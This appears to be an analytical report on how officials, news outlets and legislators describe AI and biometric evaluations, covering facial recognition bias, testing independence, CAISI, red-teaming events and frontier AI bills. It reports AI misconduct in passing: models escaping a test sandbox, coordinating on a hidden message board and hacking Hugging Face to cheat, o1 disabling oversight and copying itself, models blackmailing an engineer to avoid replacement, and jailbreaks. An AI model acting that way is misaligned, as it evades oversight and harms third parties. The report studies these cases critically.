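The Home Office published NPL's report on 4 December 2025 with its own *Summary* (2025). According to the summary, the software was more likely "in a limited set of circumstances" to "incorrectly include some demographic groups in its search results". The summary did not name the groups or give their error rates, so readers could not tell how large the difference was. At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a wrong face about one time in ten, compared with one in 2,500 for a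 White person.

"Limited" is defensible in a narrow sense, because the disparity disappears at a high enough threshold and NPL measured it only in searches for people who were not in the database. But according to the summary, the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the police's operational setting. In NPL's results, the hit rate reaches 99 per cent only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that police were using a setting where the disparity was large. This remains an inference, because the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council would not disclose the threshold to Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

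Error rates in real searches could well be higher than in the test, because the national database holds about 19 million custody photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as NPL searched.

NPL pointed out that the software is only one source of imbalance, and that the choice of whose photographs to search for can have a larger effect. It also calculated who the top wrong candidates would be if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. With no threshold, 47 per cent of these candidates were White men and 10 per cent were Black men. At a threshold of 0.70 there were far fewer wrong candidates, but the share who were White men fell to 29 per cent and the share who were Black men rose to 16 per cent.

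#### What officials knew, and how they replied

NPL shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to the Home Office's *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. Wilding and Boffey found from police documents that chief constables learned of the bias that September. The chiefs' council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change a month later.

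The Home Office's summary, published over a year after that, says the police "acted on the findings" by reissuing training and guidance. This was true, but the summary should also have said that the police had tried a stronger remedy and dropped it. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only about a week before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025) objected that the software had gone into use without adequate safeguards.

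The Home Office's main defence is that a match is only a lead. A trained operator and then an investigator check each candidate, and neither may rely on the software alone. According to the police documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, but NPL did not test how well officers catch the software's mistakes, and nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of those mistakes. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the safeguards work, and expected the inspection to start by the end of March 2026.

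In the press, Wilding and Boffey reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women "at certain settings". That ratio is correct at a setting of 0.80, where the rates were 9.9 and 0.1 per cent, but the lower rate represents about one search, so one more false positive for a White woman would have halved it. The ratio was 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70, even though the gap in percentage points was far wider there. The rates show the problem better than any of these ratios.

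#### The replacement

The Home Office has bought new software from a third company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of NPL's test states that, at some settings, the software is highly accurate with "no significant demographic variation". A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", leaving out the condition about settings. That condition is essential because police may not use those settings. The old software made no false matches for any group at 0.90, but police didn't run it there because they would have lost too many leads. The Home Office had not yet chosen the new software's operating threshold when it published the summary.

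Ministers have since been more careful in describing the new software than the old. The Home Office's *Police*, another written answer, again includes the condition about settings, along with a promise of £26 million for the new national system. But the Home Office's *Biometrics* (2026) records that a minister again told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the bias arose "in a limited set of circumstances". Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has written to ministers again with further questions about the NPL results and race discrimination.

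### Age checks in Australia

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial of 2025 tested products that verify or estimate a person's age, while the government prepared to bar under-16s from holding social media accounts. The government commissioned the trial, and the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies such products, ran it. The preliminary findings, announced in June 2025 without detailed error rates, were that age checks could be done in Australia privately and effectively. The full report, published about ten weeks later, kept that conclusion but acknowledged that face-based age estimates are less certain near the age limit, where people may need a second check.

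A product can separate children from adults very well and still struggle to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which is the harder task and the one the new law depends on. "Can be done" was a fair way to say that usable products existed, but parents could not tell from it how many teenagers those products would wrongly classify as over or under 16. The digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia was among the critics, and its chair resigned from the trial's advisory board before the full report came out. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025.

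## When an announcement says a model was independently tested, who tested it?

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the company that ran Australia's age-check trial were both independent of the developers whose software they tested. But each worked for a government. NPL's client also controlled publication, which came 21 months after the Home Office received the first findings on the police database.

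A tester can therefore be independent of one party but not of another. "Independent" is even harder to interpret for frontier models, because the developer holds the unreleased model and decides who may test it. A reader needs to know who chose the tests, who saw the results and who could delete text before publication. Announcements tend not to distinguish between five testing arrangements that differ on these points. The table gives the usual terms of each, though individual agreements vary.

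| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who sees the results | Who can delete text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests its own model | The developer | The developer and anyone it tells | The developer |
| A contractor tests it for the developer | The developer, or the contractor within the developer's brief | Both | Usually the developer, under the contract |
| A government institute tests it under a voluntary agreement | The institute, as far as its access allows | The institute, the developer and other agencies | The institute, its superiors and, if the agreement allows, the developer |
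| An outside body tests it with a right to publish | The outside body, within an agreed scope | The outside body and the developer | The outside body and, for agreed categories, the developer |
| The public tests it at an organised event | The organisers set the tasks, and participants write the prompts | The organisers and developers, then the public | The organisers |

A developer's own test isn't meaningfully independent, even if a separate team inside the company runs it. It can still be right, since developers know their models well. When a developer hires a contractor, "independent" means only that people outside the company did the work, and the contractor may want to be hired again. A contractor hired by someone else can also have an interest in the result. For example, Accenture, which sells Copilot deployment, reportedly wrote the NHS Copilot report.

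A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, but it answers to ministers and, if it has no legal powers, relies on the developer's goodwill. An outside body with publication rights can report findings that the developer dislikes, and this kind of independence probably helps readers most. Participants at a public event are independent because they have no reason to protect the companies, but the organisers decide what they attack and for how long.

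### Britain's access to models before release

British ministers' early claims about access to AI models described both what companies had promised and what they had already done. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. In a speech that October, he said that the companies had already trusted Britain with privileged access. Neither phrase necessarily means access before release, because a government can have priority access to a model that is already on sale. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, governments and companies reached a voluntary agreement on testing models before and after release.

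In February 2024 the government told the Financial Times that testing was under way and that it welcomed continuing access to models before release. Two months later, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported that most leading developers had still not given the institute that access, and that Google DeepMind had come closest. In May 2024 the institute published its first test results, for five models that the public could already use.

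The government's February statement and Politico's report can both be true, since partial access from one company is enough for testing to be "under way". But most readers would have assumed that the companies at Bletchley were generally doing what they had agreed to. The government could have prevented this misunderstanding by naming the companies that had given access, or by saying how many had.

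The claim became more accurate over time. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. That November, the British and American institutes published joint results for an upgraded version of the model.

Even "access before release" can mean a few days with the finished product or several weeks with a version that has no safeguards. An evaluator learns much more about dangerous abilities from the second. If a model refuses every question about weapons, the evaluator has measured its safeguards and learned little about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

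### CAISI's agreements of 2026

CAISI gets some of this deeper access. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its director, Chris Fall, said in the announcement that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI.

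CAISI's staff don't work for the developers, so "independent" is fair in that sense. The announcement doesn't say who chooses the tests, whether a developer can object to a finding, or when the public may see one. The number of completed evaluations shows how much testing CAISI did, but not what it found. CAISI is not independent of the Commerce Secretary, who designated it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates CAISI's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities.

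*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, misidentified the evaluator. It reported that a new multi-agency task force called TRAINS would evaluate the models. NIST had written that CAISI would do so, that evaluators from across government "may participate", and that they gave feedback through TRAINS, which CAISI convenes. The mistake matters for judging independence because the article lists the Defense Department and other security agencies among the members of TRAINS. A reader would think that these agencies, rather than a standards institute, were in charge of the measurements.

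Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer also compared the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. This difference is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because CAISI may have reported problems privately or in a classified setting. But readers can't confirm from these documents that CAISI contributed anything, as they can for the British institute.

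### The DEF CON exercise

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading developers would open their models to public testing at DEF CON, a hacker convention held in Las Vegas each August. The White House fact sheet called this an "independent exercise" in which thousands of people would evaluate the models "thoroughly", and stressed the value of tests independent of both government and the developers.

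Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped organise the event, published the results in *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024). Over two and a half days, 2,244 people attacked eight models and produced more than 17,000 conversations across 21 challenges. Participants worked in 50-minute sessions and didn't know whose model they were attacking.

The White House was only just right about "thousands", and "thoroughly" is harder to defend. If the conversations were spread evenly, each model had about 100 on each challenge, mostly with people who had less than an hour to learn the task. That is enough to find examples of many kinds of failure, a sensible aim for a public event, but not enough to establish that a model is safe from any of them.

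The attackers were independent, since they wrote their own prompts and had no obligations to the companies. The event as a whole was less independent, because the companies volunteered their models, the White House supported the exercise, and the organisers kept the models anonymous in the results. Readers could not tell which company's model had done worst, so the results put little pressure on any one developer.

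### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators gained much more access in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Complaint* (2026), which the American nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy, says the two worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. They published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI had chosen its investigators, but they could still publish a detailed and embarrassing account within about six weeks of the incident.

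*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a standing arrangement that Anthropic made with METR in October. Six METR staff received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. An official who announces that an Anthropic model was "independently evaluated" could therefore be referring to a report that the company could not block or to one that it controlled much more.

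Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its power. A bank examiner has legal authority and doesn't need the bank's permission to stay, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. But METR can publish, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. "Confidential information" could cover a great deal at an AI company, so the reports' independence will depend on how OpenAI uses its right to redact. A delay can matter more than a redaction if a report on a model's risks comes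 out after a newer model has replaced the one assessed.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* was METR's first major report under the Anthropic arrangement. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

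That reason is plausible, but it is also commercially convenient for Anthropic, and an outsider cannot tell which motive explains the redactions without seeing the deleted text. The redactions didn't stop METR from criticising the company, since it also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But they removed most of what readers would need to check METR's reasoning. METR saw the evidence, while readers have only its conclusion and its warning about how much is missing, which is easy to leave out when repeating the conclusion. AISI's November letter to the British Prime Minister reportedly drew on METR's estimate, so a minister who quoted that estimate would be passing on a figure whose main support only METR and Anthropic had seen.

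### The pause on CAISI's reports

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while agencies carried out President Trump's 2 June executive order on advanced AI. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside government.

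CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and, about a week later, its joint assessment with the UK institute of Kimi K3. An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), nevertheless reported that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research".

These reports are easiest to reconcile if the pause covered only American models, which CAISI tests before release under agreements with their developers. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese, and anyone can download them, so a report on either reveals little secret information. Alternatively, officials may have approved the two assessments as exceptions. A general end to the pause seems less likely, because the work under the executive order was not due to finish until August. The Associated Press's wording is too broad for 2026 as a whole, though it may fit CAISI's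 reports on models since July. NIST was still publishing guidance on test methods in November.

The content of the reports also changed. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Representative Ro Khanna cited news reports that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship, and asked why officials had blocked its assessments (Khanna, 2026). CAISI had measured censorship in earlier Chinese models, but its key findings for GLM-5.2 don't mention it. The administration's AI Action Plan required CAISI to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", so the omission breaks no rule. Readers can't tell whether CAISI stopped running the tests or only stopped reporting the results.

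### Who CAISI answers to

The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, also reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money. The center's $10 million annual allocation is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

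The center has also lacked stable leadership. The White House removed Collin Burns four days after he took over in April, and Fall resigned in July. The director of NIST has been acting head since then. Without a permanent director, the center is probably less able to resist unwelcome edits, but no source has shown that the White House changed any of its findings.

On 19 August the Commerce Department also revised its scientific integrity policy and dropped commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The revision also left out a provision for independent review of methods. A letter to the Commerce Secretary from another senator (Wyden, 2026) lists NIST among the bodies whose work the public relies on to be unbiased. Both letters are mainly about census and economic statistics, and neither alleges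 interference with AI tests. The revision makes interference easier to defend, but it isn't evidence that any took place.

### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order of 2 June also told agencies to create a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Developers would let the government decide whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model" and could give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to it. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but would not describe it. According to Protect Democracy, the official acknowledged that the framework was not classified but said this did not oblige the White House to share it with everyone.

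*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework. The next day officials showed it to a larger group of companies. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, they also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, although they did not intend to release the text. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies had reviewed a "current draft" and that it was unclear whether the framework was final.

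The public knows about the framework's contents only from leaks. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it defines neither term clearly. The government would keep detailed logs of who had access to a model. Various officials would carry out the review, with no single office responsible. If that is right, someone who read an announcement that "the government tested this model" could not find out which evaluator tested it, what the test involved or whether the model did well.

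The government had already acted on evidence outsiders could not check. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide within 90 minutes. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter explained that officials were worried users could get past Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons, but few specifics were public. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Since the British institute has jailbroken every system it tested, a jailbreak alone would not distinguish Fable 5 from its competitors. The government may have had evidence of something worse. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision.

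Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. It wants the text, the names of the participants, the legal authority and the criteria for choosing "trusted partners" who get early access to models. Eight days after the lawsuit, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged the President to release the framework.

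The first documents arrived quickly, but the government had redacted nearly everything of interest in the 132 pages, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

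### The case for secrecy

Officials have reasons to keep some test results secret. If they publish that a model can break into a certain kind of system, attackers learn which model to steal or jailbreak. Published test questions can end up in training data, which makes later scores unreliable. If developers knew the exact threshold at which a model became "covered", they could aim just below it. The executive order therefore requires a classified process for measuring cyber abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

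Voluntary testing is another reason to keep some findings private, because a company that expects the government to publish every weakness may offer a less capable version of its model, or no model at all. Private findings can also lead to repairs before release, which protect the public even if the findings are never published.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supports the security effort, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on it and businesses use it to avoid unsafe products. His letter, reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), also endorsed the NSA's role and warned about theft by foreign adversaries.

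Security is a strong reason to withhold attack methods, test questions and thresholds. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the name of the evaluator, the version of the model, the length of the test and the rules on who can delete text, since none of these would help anyone attack a computer. Scores are an intermediate case, and the UK institute compromises by publishing many of its results but withholding the details of its most dangerous tasks. Protect Democracy isn't asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so the strongest arguments for secrecy don't apply to most of what it wants. Whether to name the trusted partners is a harder question, because a list of organisations that hold unreleased models would be useful to a thief.

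## How do bills, laws and legislators' letters describe AI evaluations?

Legislators cite past tests in letters and press releases as reasons to act, and they write bills that require new ones. In recent American texts, the citations contain some clear errors, mostly about what happened and which model was involved. Defining evaluation in a bill as something no test can deliver is a more serious mistake than misdescribing a result, because the definition stays in force until the legislature changes it. The definitions in these texts are often careful, but in one major bill the drafters expected far more certainty from testing than evaluators can offer.

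### The DeepSeek results in Congress

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, responded almost immediately to CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. Axios quoted him as hoping the report would "encourage more bipartisan support" for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. He did not misquote the report's findings, because he did not cite any.

The evaluation only partly supports his bill. LaHood and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2025, almost eight months before CAISI published anything, largely because they feared that DeepSeek's app would pass Americans' data to the Chinese government. CAISI did not test whether the app would do this, though its hijacking results give a different reason to keep DeepSeek-based agents away from government email and passwords. A reader would be wrong to take LaHood's remark to mean that government tests had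 confirmed the original worry.

Senator Ted Budd was more specific in a June 2026 letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). He accurately credited the center with showing the "relative capability" of Chinese and American models. He also wrote that it had published research on "significant security vulnerabilities" in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

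Budd's word "significant" is fair for models that answered 94 per cent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. "Unsafe Chinese platforms" is too broad, because CAISI tested only one company's models in that evaluation and did not test its online platform. CAISI's later result for GLM-5.2, which Budd could not have known, shows the risk of extending a finding from one company to a country.

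Budd's footnote for the security claim cites NIST's press release, not the technical report. The release includes Commerce Secretary Lutnick's warning about "foreign AI" but has no general statement of the evaluation's limits. Budd's phrase is closer to Lutnick's warning than to CAISI's measurements, but the letter doesn't show where his staff got it.

His footnote on capability also leads to a page in NIST's news section, but that page is CAISI's actual evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with scores, margins of error and a description of the method. The two footnotes look alike, so readers can't tell from them that one leads to a test report and the other to a minister-style quotation followed by some figures.

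### Incidents cited as reasons for a law

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cited two recent events to justify the bill and described both imprecisely.

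The release from Lieu's office attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to a single model, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, which it says "went rogue" and "escaped its testing sandbox". But two models took part, and OpenAI had not yet released one of them, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported the same day. Lieu's office may have drafted its text before it knew this.

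Leaving out the unreleased model matters for deciding what the law should cover. Lieu's office wrote that the bill addresses these incidents and future ones in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". Readers who think the incidents involved only a product already on sale will assume that a law about deployed models would have covered them. Such a law may not cover an unreleased model running on its developer's own servers, so legislators who know about that model have to decide whether their bill should apply to models used only inside a company.

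"Went rogue" is also vague. According to TechCentral.ie, the models were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test. Breaking into another company to cheat is alarming, but it is a narrower failure than the phrase suggests. Better isolation of test systems is part of the remedy.

The release's other example is the suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. Lieu's office wrote that the models' hacking abilities were "so advanced" that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut them down. The reported concern, at least for Fable 5, was that users could get past its safeguards. The two problems need different remedies because a developer can strengthen a safeguard without making the model less capable. The department had published few specifics, so Lieu's office had no public test result to support its explanation. The release also left out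 that the department had lifted the controls three weeks earlier.

A supporter quoted in the same release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was clearer about the setting. He said that "in controlled testing" advanced models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown, so readers could tell that this did not happen in ordinary use. But he named no evaluator, model or rate. He may have meant the tests that Apollo Research, an evaluation company, published in December 2024. In those tests, OpenAI's o1 tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in only about 5 per cent of runs and to copy itself in about 2 per cent. Apollo had strongly pushed it to pursue a goal, and the servers were simulated. Those results show that a model can behave this way, but readers would need to know the rate and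 the prompting to judge how often it might.

Four months later, Representative Sara Jacobs gave a similar reason for another bill, the SAFE AI Act. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Unlike Lieu's office, she was right to use the plural "models". Her present tense suggests that this happens regularly, but the best-documented case is a single episode with one victim. Her statement is defensible as a politician's summary, and by then there had been a detailed public investigation of the incident.

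All these sponsors relied on incidents more than on scores. That is understandable, because voters can understand a break-in without a baseline or margin of error. It also makes the bills less likely to have a findings clause with outdated test results. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, goes straight from its title to its definitions, with no findings clause in between. The "sense of Congress" clause in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) refers to AI advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" but names no model or test.

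### What a compute threshold measures

A law that requires evaluations of frontier models has to define "frontier model". Most drafters use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train the model. For language models, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that formula, training a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations.

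That is the threshold in California's SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, and in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) correctly describes it as a count of the operations used in the original training run and later modifications.

Compute serves as a proxy for capability because, for years, developers who used more of it got better models. But it measures how much computation went into training, not what the model can do. Two models trained with the same compute can differ because one had better data or a better training method. A model's abilities also depend on the software around it and how long it may work on a problem. A model just below a compute threshold can therefore outscore one just above it on every test.

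Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill with Lori Trahan, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it focuses oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models". But the bill's text covers the models that took the most computing to train. The two groups probably overlapped a great deal in July 2026, so the statement would have misled few readers. The overlap will shrink if training becomes more efficient.

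The bill would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. Every two years the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would decide whether "an increase is warranted". The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. A dangerous model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. That is half the legal threshold, so a new developer could train an equally dangerous model without the law applying.

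The falling price of computing is a reason to let the threshold change, but not a reason to allow only increases. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10²⁶ operations, and many of those models will be unremarkable by then. If the threshold isn't raised, a law meant for a handful of developers could come to cover hundreds.

The European Union's AI Act treats compute as evidence of a model's capability, whereas the FRONTIER Act uses it to define a frontier model. The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them, but the developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The EU threshold is also ten times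 lower than the American bill's, so a model can fall under the EU's rules on "systemic risk" without being a "frontier model" under the bill, even though both classifications rest on the same test results.

The Office of Sen. Budd notes that under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, agencies will instead use classified cyber benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered". This comes closer to measuring what the government cares about. But nobody outside the process can check a secret score against a secret threshold, whereas a company can calculate its own training compute and outsiders can often estimate it.

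### What counts as an evaluation

A law can require a test of a model, a review of the developer's safety procedures, or an audit of whether the developer followed them. All three get called evaluation, but only a test of the model produces new evidence about what it can do.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on "transparency, safety frameworks, and incident reporting". Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise the assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The last item is useful because it shows who ran the tests. The law sets no pass mark. It forbids developers to make materially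 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but that ban doesn't apply to officials who describe the same tests.

The EU's AI Act is more demanding about the testing itself. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). "Standardised" and "state of the art" conflict while the methods are changing this fast, because a protocol takes time to standardise and the best evaluators may have moved on by then. Still, the stated purpose is to identify and reduce risks, and a test can do that without proving that none remain.

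#### Assessment in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation". The July text defines an "assessment" as a licensed private organisation's review of whether a developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation are adequate. It applies only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The reviewer must propose benchmarks and methods when it applies for its licence, so it may well test models. But the definition covers the company's arrangements, so an announcement that a developer had "passed an independent evaluation" under this law could mislead readers who took it to mean that someone had tried to make the model misbehave.

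A separate annual audit applies to a wider group of developers. The auditor checks whether the company complied with its own published framework, so a company can comply fully with a weak one. In that framework, the developer also identifies the "risk thresholds" at which a capability counts as dangerous, subject to minimum requirements that the regulator would write. Two companies could therefore get the same score on the same biology test, reach opposite conclusions about whether the capability is dangerous, and both pass their audits.

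The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Audits must follow "generally accepted" approaches, which accountants already have. NIST was still asking for comments on draft evaluation guidance for frontier AI in November 2026, so the auditing profession in that field is only beginning to form.

The bill's standard for success is harder to meet than any of this. Reviewers judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation "to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

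To apply that standard, someone has to estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe, multiply it by the harm, and compare the total with the value of everything useful the model might do. An evaluation provides a small part of this. It might show that a model completes a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts, but it can't show how many people would try such an attack, how well their targets are defended, or how valuable the model is to medicine. If a model had 100 million users and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per user each year, the expected number of disasters would be 100 a year, and no test suite of a few thousand runs could detect a rate that low. Test results can inform the weighing of benefits against risks, but the decision is a political judgement, perhaps a reasonable one.

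The licensing rules make the problem worse. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach the acceptable level. If a model that a licensed organisation had verified later fell short, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence unless the organisation showed that it had identified the failure and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer had ignored them. The rules make no exception for a weakness that no available method could have found.

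The drafters had a sensible aim, since a reviewer that loses nothing when it is wrong may approve things without scrutiny. They also made the use of obsolete methods a ground for revocation. But the provision is the closest any of these texts comes to treating an evaluation as proof of safety. A careful organisation would have to promise more than it knows or decline to apply. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

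#### Incidents and tests

The same bill is much better drafted where it defines the "critical safety incidents" that developers would have to report. These include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The definition thus separates what a model did in a staged scenario from what it did unprompted. The state laws also cover deceptive techniques, but an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

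In 2025 Anthropic put its models in a fictional company where they could stop their own replacement by threatening to expose an engineer's affair, and they often made the threat. Under the FRONTIER Act's exclusion, that would be a test result, not an incident. The July escape by OpenAI's models would be an incident, because OpenAI was not trying to make them break out and because loss of control counts as an incident in its own right.

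Under the exclusion, a developer that found a dangerous tendency in a staged test would not have to report it as an incident, even though such a test can reveal the tendency months before it appears in use. Requiring these reports could be worse, because a company that had to file one after every alarming test would have a reason to run fewer tests.

#### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Two stronger bills appeared in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

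| Text | Who evaluates | What follows from the result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, with any outside evaluators it uses | The developer publishes a summary |
| EU AI Act | The developer, though the Commission can run its own tests | The developer must reduce the risks it finds |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | No binding federal safety standard, but the government could block dangerous models |
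| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government approves or refuses release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |

An approval is a decision to accept a risk based on test results, not a finding that the risk is zero. Officials will be tempted to announce it as a finding of safety, and most people will hear "the government approved this model" as "the government found this model safe". Britain's AI Security Institute avoided this confusion by refusing from the start to designate any system "safe". A regulator with the power to license can't avoid it so easily, because every release it permits looks like an endorsement.

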